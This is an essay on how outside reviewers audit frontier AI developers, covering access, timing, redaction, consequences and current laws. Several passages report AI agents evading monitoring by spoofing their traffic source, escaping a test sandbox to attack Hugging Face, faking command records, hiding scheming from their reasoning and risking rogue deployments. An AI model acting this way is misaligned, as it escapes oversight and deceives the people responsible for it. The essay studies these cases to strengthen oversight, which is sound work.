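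Monitoring is also hard to judge from outside. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The system only monitored traffic it identified as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could avoid monitoring by changing one setting to make its traffic appear to come from somewhere else. A bug also left subagents, which an agent starts to do part of a job, unmonitored. METR thought the problem with the setting would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems.

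A developer could have offered a statistic instead, but statistics about monitoring can hide important gaps. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored. In July 2026, its agents broke out of a test and attacked the software company Hugging Face, and the monitors that read agents' chains of thought weren't running on the tests involved. A reviewer needs to know which activity is unmonitored, as well as how much.

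Records can be incomplete or falsified, so reviewers with full access to them may still not know what happened. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their commands. Charnock and colleagues recommend combining evidence from the systems themselves, the staff and the documents, and checking each source against the others. For instance, an engineer's account of how a monitor works can show that a document is out of date, and a live test can show that both the account and the document are wrong.

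In their January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an audit can give. The levels depend on access, but also on how much the auditor takes the company's word for:

- **Level 1** is the best practice of the time. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system, such as whether a model has a dangerous ability.
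- **Level 2** needs more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor can judge risks across the company, including those from models that it uses only internally.
- **Levels 3 and 4** require the auditor to take still less for granted. At level 4 she could rule out the possibility that the company was deceiving her about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all developers of the most capable AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet, either technically or organisationally. So no current review proves that a developer is honest. METR's access to Anthropic in autumn 2026 probably comes closest to level 2, but METR still had to trust much of what it saw.

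Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need to protect test questions they have kept private, because a test loses its value once the developer has seen it. If a reviewer working inside the company runs her questions on a company laptop that logs everything she does, the developer has a copy of them. She may do better to use one set of questions inside the company and keep another set outside it.

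### What deeper access costs

Bringing reviewers into the developer's office can be safer than letting them connect from home, which matters because developers often cite security as a reason to keep reviewers out. A remote reviewer needs passwords or keys that work over the internet, and anyone who steals them might be able to copy the model or tamper with it. On site, the developer can supply the laptop, limit what it can open and check what leaves the building.

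The reviewer will also learn more on site, some of it by accident. She may overhear a conversation about a training method unrelated to her review. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping her away from unrelated work and making her wait before she can join a competitor. They point out that a reviewer under strict rules could pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee, who may be able to move straight to a competitor.

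Legal risk is harder to remove, because a court can order a reviewer to hand over what she has collected. In one case, a US federal court made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. A company lawyer may therefore advise against showing the reviewer the minutes of a board meeting, even if nobody wants to hide them from her. The contract can require her to tell the company about a court order and ask the court to keep the material confidential, but the court may refuse.

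Reviewers also need time, money and computing power to make use of deep access. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack but spent six. The material included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, which was too much to read in that time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. The reviewers also couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

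People worry most that an embedded reviewer will lose her distance from the developer, and for good reason. A reviewer who spends a year with the safety team will come to like some of them, and she will know whose work a harsh finding would damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same problem with the inspectors it stations at each nuclear plant, so it rotates them. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the embedded reviewer's colleagues outside the developer check her findings, which seems to take fewer resources than rotation.

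Reviewers can lose some independence from a company even if they don't work in its office. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR disclosed that its need for good relations with companies had affected how it designed the project and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but a reviewer with no relationship to protect might work harder to substantiate a weak claim.

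Deep access is worth these drawbacks for claims about training and internal use, because a reviewer has almost no other way to check them. It is much less useful for checking a claim that the public product refuses to help with weapons, because an outside team can do that through an API and will find it easier to be blunt.

### Four times to review

A reviewer can examine the plan for testing a model, the final version of the model before release, its training and internal use, or the model after release.

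Problems are easiest to fix when the reviewer examines the plan. If the reviewer thinks that a threshold is too high or that the developer has overlooked a danger, the developer can correct this before testing begins. Britain had a similar aim when it moved its committee's scrutiny of regulations to the options stage. Both approaches also have a similar weakness, since a reviewer can't tell from a plan whether the developer will follow it.

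Testing before release has been the usual practice in AI. OpenAI has let outside groups test early checkpoints before deployment since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these tests included long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. A bad result at this stage can still stop a release. However, the finished model may look better than its development history would justify.

Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model appears to do what people want while secretly pursuing something else. Signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear because the model has learned to leave them out of its reasoning or make them sound innocent. A reviewer who sees only the final checkpoint would miss them.

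Some evidence supports this worry. During one phase of training OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%, according to research cited by Charnock and colleagues. A reviewer with access to only the final model would have seen the high level but not the rise, and would have had less chance of finding its cause. Charnock and colleagues also describe an Anthropic model called Hacker-Opus, which was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment tests had not detected severe misalignment in the model.

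Apollo proposes a "training-run assessment" instead. The reviewer examines checkpoints from different stages of training, the tasks the model practised on, how the developer scored its attempts, and how staff responded to warning signs. She can work from samples. If one practice task in 200 rewards cheating, a random sample of 300 has a 78% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰), though she still has to spot the flaw. Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it would gain if developers adopted the idea.

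Apollo has also argued that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. The timing alone makes this persuasive, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before a review of a release-ready model would have begun. Part of the fault also lay outside the model. Even a perfect test of the model through an API wouldn't have revealed the vulnerable sandbox software through which the agents escaped, or that some of the monitors weren't running.

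Testing models could still help prevent such incidents. METR found that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how their test was scored. A test of an earlier checkpoint might have revealed that tendency and given OpenAI a reason to strengthen the sandbox. But somebody would have had to run it while the model was still in development, which is Apollo's point.

A reviewer can test a saved checkpoint while training continues, so developers need not fear that reviews during training will slow them down. A hesitant company could start by running the reviewer's tests itself and sending her the results, although she would then have to trust that it ran them properly.

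After release, a reviewer can use evidence from millions of real conversations but can no longer affect the release. Reviews at this stage are best for checking whether the developer's earlier predictions were right.

A developer also has to decide how often to invite the reviewer back. If it decides case by case, it may invite her only when it expects a favorable review. A fixed schedule prevents this but lets the developer put things in order before each review. Food inspectors avoid both problems by arriving unannounced, but an AI company might need days to vet a new reviewer and set up her computer. A reviewer with permanent access can make a spot check at any time, which is one of the better arguments for granting it.

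Findings go out of date whatever the schedule. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. For example, METR's findings about Anthropic's monitors in March 2026 applied to the monitors in use that month. If Anthropic has since replaced them, those findings are no reason to trust or distrust the new monitors.

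### Who decides what the public reads

A developer can let a reviewer see everything and still control what anyone else learns. It may leave the review unannounced, let the reviewer confirm only that it took place, or allow the reviewer to publish a summary or a detailed report with the evidence. Confirming a review without publishing findings can be worse than silence, because people may assume that the developer passed. Outsiders need the detailed report to judge whether the reviewer's conclusions follow from the evidence.

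METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing or allowing it. The report covered the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally.

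METR divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which of its non-public facts could appear in the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small corrections. These terms were an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, which let a company review and approve the whole text.

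Each company could leave the project silently at any point before it approved its facts for publication, so a company that disliked its private report could have stayed out of the public one. Four companies stayed, and readers can't know whether a fifth left. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The public report omits some interesting supporting details without a note.

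METR offered these terms to get four rival companies to take part in something new, and it probably couldn't have got stricter ones. In a regular review, though, letting a company withdraw without the public knowing is a serious flaw. At a minimum, the reviewer should be free to announce the review when it begins, as METR was for its spring 2026 reviews of Anthropic.

The permitted grounds for redaction also vary. METR and Redwood Research could always publish an agreed description of the purpose and terms of their work at OpenAI, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a narrower rule. The company could remove information that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

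Amodei's rule is good, but a company could still get around it. Almost any detail of how a developer trains a model is commercially sensitive, and the most embarrassing facts are often such details. Suppose a reviewer finds that a developer skipped a safety check to finish training two weeks early. The company can't cut the sentence for being embarrassing, but it might cut it for revealing the training schedule. A neutral person trusted by both sides could settle such disputes, if the contract names that person in advance.

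The reviewer should be free to mark each redaction, describe what kind of information is missing and say whether the omission affects her conclusions. METR did some of this in its October 2026 study of Anthropic, which included a table of the evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

### GovAI's seven questions

Nobody has settled on standard terms for embedded evaluators, so each developer and reviewer negotiate their own. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that the two sides should answer before work begins, with a recommendation for each:

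| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What will evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, model alignment | At least all three |
| How will they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as staff who do similar work |
| How long will they stay? | A fixed period, as long as needed, permanently | Permanently |
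| When will they review? | Case by case, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Until permanent access is possible, on a schedule and after important events |
| What terms will apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of them in advance |
| What will they publish? | Nothing, a bare statement, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
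| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

They would let the developer refuse a request for information only if it gives the evaluator a specific reason. The rule is useful even for a small review, because the evaluator can include the refusal and the reason in the report, whereas an unanswered request tends to be forgotten.

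The recommendations are based on little evidence. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, reviewers had worked inside a leading AI developer only twice, once for three weeks and once for six days. As far as they knew, nobody had tried an embedded assessment of the limits on agents, one of the three subjects they want every review to cover. The three-week visit revealed flaws that an outsider would have struggled to find, but nobody knows how many more a team would find in a year, or whether Anthropic's own staff could have found the same flaws for less money.

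Permanent review teams at several companies, each publishing a detailed report every three months, would need many more qualified reviewers than now exist. If reviewers are scarce, a team may do more good by spending two months at each of three developers than by spending six months at the most cooperative one.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised an outside team ongoing access to Anthropic, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessors. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company.

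In October, Anthropic set up three tiers of evaluator and gave a METR team employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares these arrangements, based partly on what Amodei promised.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Three tiers, with a METR team given employee-like access | Four organisations, each with its own subject |
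| Systems and records | Similar to what internal risk assessors can see, as promised | Selected models, checkpoints, data and monitoring records, depending on the task |
| Staff | Similar to internal risk assessors, as promised | Pre-approved staff under Apollo's terms, others on request |
| Length | Ongoing, as promised | A first phase, with four months for Apollo |
| Grounds for redaction | Security, commercial secrets, legal privilege and third parties' secrets, as promised | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
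| Can the company cut a finding for being unfavourable? | No, as promised | No, under Apollo's terms |
| Can the evaluator discuss what is missing? | METR did so in October | Yes, under Apollo's terms |

Anthropic and OpenAI have fairly similar rules on redaction. They differ more on access, as Anthropic promised an evaluator general access and OpenAI gave each evaluator access for a particular job.

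Apollo's agreement is the clearest example of OpenAI's approach. Mowshowitz quotes the terms, under which a team of six will spend four months testing four claims:

1. Training didn't give the models a reason to subvert OpenAI's control.
2. Strong tests don't get them to do so.
3. They haven't tried to do so during internal use.
4. If they reasoned about doing so, OpenAI could detect it.

The claims depend on one another. If the fourth is false, a lack of detected attempts only weakly supports the third, because the models might have planned attempts that nobody could see. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on tests, internal use and detection, and will list the questions it couldn't assess.

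Building a review around claims makes it hard for the company to redefine success afterwards, because everyone knows beforehand what the reviewer is trying to find out. But the reviewer might not look at anything outside the claims. If an agent at OpenAI did serious damage through carelessness, without trying to subvert anyone's control, all four claims could still be true.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. The rule protects readers from gossip and honest mistakes, but asking for confirmation may reveal who talked, and an employee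 who realises this may say nothing.

METR has a narrow scope but more freedom to set its own priorities within it. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and records from the monitors. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

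Critics say this isn't what Altman promised. In an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the assessors, they must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thinks auditors need the access of an employee rather than of someone hired for a specific job, and accused OpenAI of quietly abandoning the pledge. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, without mentioning Altman's promise. He was still glad the programme existed and hoped it would lead to something better.

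OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to staff who weren't on the list and had a way to get official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, including those most important for checking its safety claims. ITPro reports that the access also covers source code and technical documentation.

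The critics are right about the promise, since an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to answer a colleague's question. Whether the limits will spoil the reviews depends on the claim. To check the first claim, about whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo mostly needs checkpoints and training records, which OpenAI has agreed to share in part. The lack of Slack access is a much bigger problem for the third claim, about whether models have attempted subversion inside the company, because it would help a great deal to read what staff wrote to each other on the day something odd happened.

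It is too early to compare results. METR has published its October study of Anthropic, but OpenAI said in November that its assessors' reports were still to come. If Apollo's four months began in November, they will end in March 2027. Readers of the assessors' reports should check how many confirmations OpenAI declined to give, and on which claims.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI fired three safety employees: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

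Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, that OpenAI put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. He calls the stated reason a pretext. Wang warned that remaining staff would learn not to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

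OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what their public letter had covered. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It agreed with the letter that AI models should remain possible to monitor, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

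Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI didn't specify in its statement what information the three mishandled or who received it, and said it generally keeps such matters private. That is normal for an employer, but it prevents outsiders from checking the accusation. The three former employees, like OpenAI, have an interest in being believed. Both accounts may be partly right if the employees told METR things that they thought were part of the job but their managers thought were secret.

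The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. OpenAI instead signed an agreement with METR the following month, but critics think METR's access is insufficient.

The dismissals could harm later reviews even if OpenAI was justified. An employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information, but not what they did, can't tell what is permitted, so the safest choice is to tell a reviewer as little as possible. Apollo's terms may add to this caution, since unapproved employees can't talk substantively with the assessors until OpenAI knows about it.

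A developer can help staff speak openly with reviewers by giving them a written list of what they may discuss and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it. The reviewer should ask to see the list before her first interview. If there isn't one, she should say so in her report, because reassuring answers are weaker evidence when staff don't know which answers could get them fired.

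## What should follow from an adverse review

A reviewer can have good access and publish everything she found, and the developer can still release its model the next morning. Whoever commissions a review should therefore settle beforehand what will happen if the evidence turns out to be inadequate. These are the main possibilities, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The reviewer advises the developer privately.
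2. She publishes her verdict.
3. The developer has to respond in writing.
4. The developer has to revise its report and resubmit it.
5. The developer can't release the model unless a named executive overrides the reviewer on the record.
6. The developer can't release the model until a regulator allows it.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten days. In its risk report, it rates the risk of the model helping a beginner make a biological weapon as "low". Its main evidence is a trial in which 20 beginners did laboratory work with the model and 20 without. Two people in each group succeeded. The reviewer points out that such a small trial would usually fail to detect even a doubling of the success rate, so the result doesn't support a rating of "low". She doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. A large enough trial would take two months, and each day of delay would cost the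 developer $2 million.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, evaluations often need 20 business days or more.

### Advice and publicity

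Private advice is quick and embarrasses nobody. Staff may show the reviewer unfinished work or admit faults they would defend in public. In the invented case, the reviewer could phone the head of safety the same afternoon, and the company might strengthen the model's filter on biological questions before release.

If the review is private, the company could also change nothing in response without anyone outside knowing, and it could still truthfully announce that an independent expert had examined its report. Privacy lets the reviewer be frank, but it also gives her less reason to be careful, because nobody will check her work. If she wants the company to keep listening, she may concentrate on the faults it is willing to fix.

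If a reviewer publishes an adverse verdict, customers, insurers and regulators can act on it. But journalists may report that an expert has called the model dangerous when she found only that the trial was too small. The developer can weaken the review's effect by publishing it on a busy launch day, quoting only its favorable part, or withholding it until a newer model has replaced the one she reviewed. Setting a publication date before the review begins, no later than the model's release, prevents that delay.

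When a review will be made public, the reviewer may soften her wording to keep her access, or sharpen it because a harsh verdict gets more attention. Requiring her to explain each rating helps against both, since other experts can then see when a rating doesn't match the faults she lists.

### A written response or a second draft

A duty to respond requires the developer to answer each finding by a set date, stating what it will change or why it disagrees. This takes little effort, leaves the decision with the people accountable for it, and gives readers both sides of the argument. The developer in the example might answer that it will run the larger trial after release and block the relevant requests until then. Readers could then ask how well the blocking works, which is more useful than asking whether the model is "safe".

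A developer can fulfill its duty to respond without saying anything specific, for instance by writing that it values the feedback and is always improving its evaluations. To prevent this, the contract can require the developer to accept or reject each finding, and to name an action, a date and a person responsible for each finding it accepts. The reviewer should then be able to comment on the answers.

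The reviewer may be tempted to add small recommendations that the company will readily accept, because a high acceptance rate makes her look influential. If the company accepts 18 of her 20 recommendations, the rate is 90%, but the two it rejects may be the larger trial and the delay. Any count of accepted recommendations should therefore separate out those about claims that the assessment's conclusion depends on.

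The British and EU panels send documents back for revision and resubmission, which usually gets them fixed. In the example, though, the developer can't run a two-month trial in ten days. It could instead rewrite the claim to say that it doesn't know whether the model would double a beginner's chances, but that its filter will stop most attempts. If it has good evidence about the filter, the reviewer should pass the new version, because the evidence now supports its claims.

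A developer can always pass a review of evidence by claiming less. After an adverse review, it can resubmit its report without the claim that the risk is low, and leave the model unchanged. Resubmission can therefore protect the public only if another rule specifies which claims a developer must establish before releasing a model.

A developer can wear a reviewer down, for example by sending 200 new pages the day before the deadline. A reviewer who has told the company how to fix its report may also find it hard to reject the second draft, because she is partly judging her own advice. A colleague who didn't write the first review could rate the final version instead.

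### Who can stop the release

Under the fifth option, an adverse review stops the release unless a named executive overrides it on the record. In the example, the chief executive would have to sign a statement acknowledging that the trial can't rule out a doubling and giving her reasons for going ahead. People read a document more carefully when they have to sign it, and the board, a court or a journalist can refer to the statement if something goes wrong.

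If the chief executive signs an override every month, it becomes a formality. The company should publish the number of overrides and have its board examine each one. A company may also avoid the rule by describing the release as something else. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't count giving outsiders a model mainly to research or evaluate it as deployment. Some company will probably try to use this exception for a "research preview" open to a hundred thousand people, which would stretch the definition.

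An override can make a reviewer harsher, because someone else takes final responsibility. It can also make her more timid if she knows that a bad rating will force the chief executive, who decides whether to invite her back, to sign an awkward statement.

Only a regulator can stop a developer that is determined to go ahead. Because a regulator's rule applies to every company, none loses customers to a less careful competitor by waiting. In the example, the developer would have to run the larger trial, and the delay would cost it about $120 million. If the model turned out to be harmless, the developer would have spent that money to find that out, but if it really doubled beginners' success, the regulator would have kept it from the public.

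The developer could sue, lobby, or release the model first in another country. A bar on release also doesn't cover internal use, such as the testing during which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

A bar is also the most likely of the six to distort the rating. If the reviewer is 80% sure that her criticism is right, an adverse rating has a one-in-five chance of costing the developer $120 million for nothing. She may therefore rate the trial "adequate, with comments", though she would have called it inadequate in a private phone call. A regulator has the opposite problem, because people will blame it if a model it approved causes a disaster, but few will notice the lost benefits of a harmless model it blocked.

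The best protection is for one person to rate the evidence and another to decide the consequence, so that the rating means the same thing whether it leads to a phone call or a ban. The consequence can then depend on how bad the harm would be. A written response is probably enough for a claim about rude answers, but a claim about biological weapons should require at least a signed override. A developer can accept the first five options by contract, but the sixth needs a law.

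### What current rules require

None of the rules in the table automatically stops a release when an outside reviewer finds the evidence inadequate. Most don't require anyone to judge the evidence.

| Rule | Who is reviewed | What the reviewer examines | What is published | What an adverse finding triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The model, through new tests | A summary of the developer's report, where needed | The developer must take it into account, and the regulator may act |
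| California SB 53 | Nobody | Nothing | How far outside evaluators were involved | Nothing directly |
| California SB 813 | Developers that volunteer | Risks or compliance, depending on the job | No results for any developer | Nothing directly, though a court may consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who has a covered audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | Details of the auditor | Nothing for the developer |
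| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance and internal controls | A summary and a redacted report | Recommendations, and possibly a fine for the underlying breach |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Nothing | Much the same as SB 53 | Nothing directly |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Whether controls work as intended | Nothing specified | A board committee sees that the company fixes the problem |

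The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified outside evaluators test any model that could pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days.

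The evaluators don't have to say whether the developer's whole argument holds. The developer includes their findings in a report to the EU's AI Office and decides, by its own published criteria, whether the risk is acceptable. If the AI Office disagrees, the Commission can test the model itself, demand changes, and in serious cases restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the closest thing in the table to a ban that only a regulator can lift, but the regulator has to choose to impose it.

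California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model. The summary must state how far outside evaluators were involved, and a developer that used none can report that. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a July 2025 draft would also have required annual audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the audits before it passed the bill.

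SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. BillTrack50 (2025) puts the maximum penalty for breaking the law at $1 million. Once the developer in the invented case has read in an adverse review that its trial could easily miss a doubling, it will find it harder to argue that publishing "low risk" was reasonable. A cautious company lawyer might respond by correcting the claim, or by asking the reviewer to give her advice over the phone so that there is no written record.

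In September 2026, California added two laws about reviewers. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set up a process for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). These organizations may charge a market rate but can't tie their fee to the result, and they must report each year on their methods and funding. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary, and no developer has to hire one.

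If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The developer will want to mention audits that went well, while the injured person's lawyer will want to see any that went badly. The prospect of a lawsuit might make developers take a reviewer's findings more seriously, but it might also make them reluctant to have those findings in writing.

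The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people can't sell audits of compliance with state law. It also bans auditors from negotiating for a job with a client during the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor gives the report to the client. A dishonest auditor can be removed from the register, but the law doesn't penalize a developer for a bad result.

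### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first American state to require an outside audit of AI developers. SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois requirement applies to the same large developers as California's SB 53 and starts in January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes large enough.

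Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act, and any other material she reasonably needs. For security, the developer can require her to read this material on site and can restrict her notes. She reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, recommends improvements, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving her report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General.

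This appears to be an audit of compliance. If the developer's framework calls for "a trial with human participants" before each release, a trial with 40 people meets that requirement even if it proves little.

The auditor may still have to review the evidence, because she must check compliance with a whole section of the Act, which includes the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To decide whether "low risk" was reasonable to publish, she would have to look at the trial. Legislators also seem to have had this kind of review in mind elsewhere in the Act, because a federal law can replace the Act only if that law requires outside audits of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether auditors will read their task this broadly, and a developer will probably prefer one who doesn't.

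An adverse audit carries no penalty by itself, and the developer doesn't have to accept or even answer its recommendations. The Attorney General can sue if the developer skips the audit, fails to publish the report, makes misleading statements or breaks its own framework. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. In the invented case, the first fine would equal the cost of half a day of delay. The Act also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break than a detailed one.

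Oddly, from January 2027 the Act does bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, which mainly lists the developer's addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day.

NPR reported in the autumn that no law required outside evaluations. This is still correct if an evaluation means testing a model or judging the case for its safety, since Illinois and New York require neither. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same basic template as the California and Illinois laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the template as the basis of a de facto national standard.

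### The White House Accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its wording. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check those controls, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

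As written, the last promise is stronger than anything in the Illinois audit, because it requires somebody to act on a bad finding. But the Accord is voluntary, the committee is the company's own, and the signatories didn't promise to publish the auditor's reports. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord also creates no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, though the companies will meet to agree on standards.

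The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended". A filter can work as intended and still let a beginner get dangerous help if it was designed to block too little. In the invented case, an auditor working under the Accord could test the biology filter without reading the trial.

The US government has no compulsory review either. In June, Trump signed an order creating a federal review of models before release, but PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that it is voluntary. But the Accord's signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

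OpenAI has proposed a federal framework with outside audits and a "procurement gate", which would presumably keep the government from buying models that don't meet the requirements. Losing federal contracts would hurt some developers far more than a $1 million fine. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI presents the framework as a list of duties when it is a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. For example, officials can't refuse to buy from companies that fail an audit until someone has defined what it takes to pass.

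### How audits work under the EU's Digital Services Act

Some large technology companies already have to answer outside auditors in writing. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks from their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and to take reasonable measures against them. Article 37 also requires each company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as part of the same trend.

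The auditor rates the platform's performance of each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. Unless that opinion is fully positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the measures. It may refuse a recommendation, but must justify the refusal and describe any alternative. It must publish the audit and its own report within three months of receiving the audit.

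DSA auditors have to judge evidence as well as conduct, because the law requires platforms to assess risks diligently. A platform that files a flimsy assessment on time has still broken the law. In Illinois, by contrast, a developer's main duty is to follow a framework it writes for itself. So whether a compliance audit examines the evidence depends largely on how legislators word the duty.

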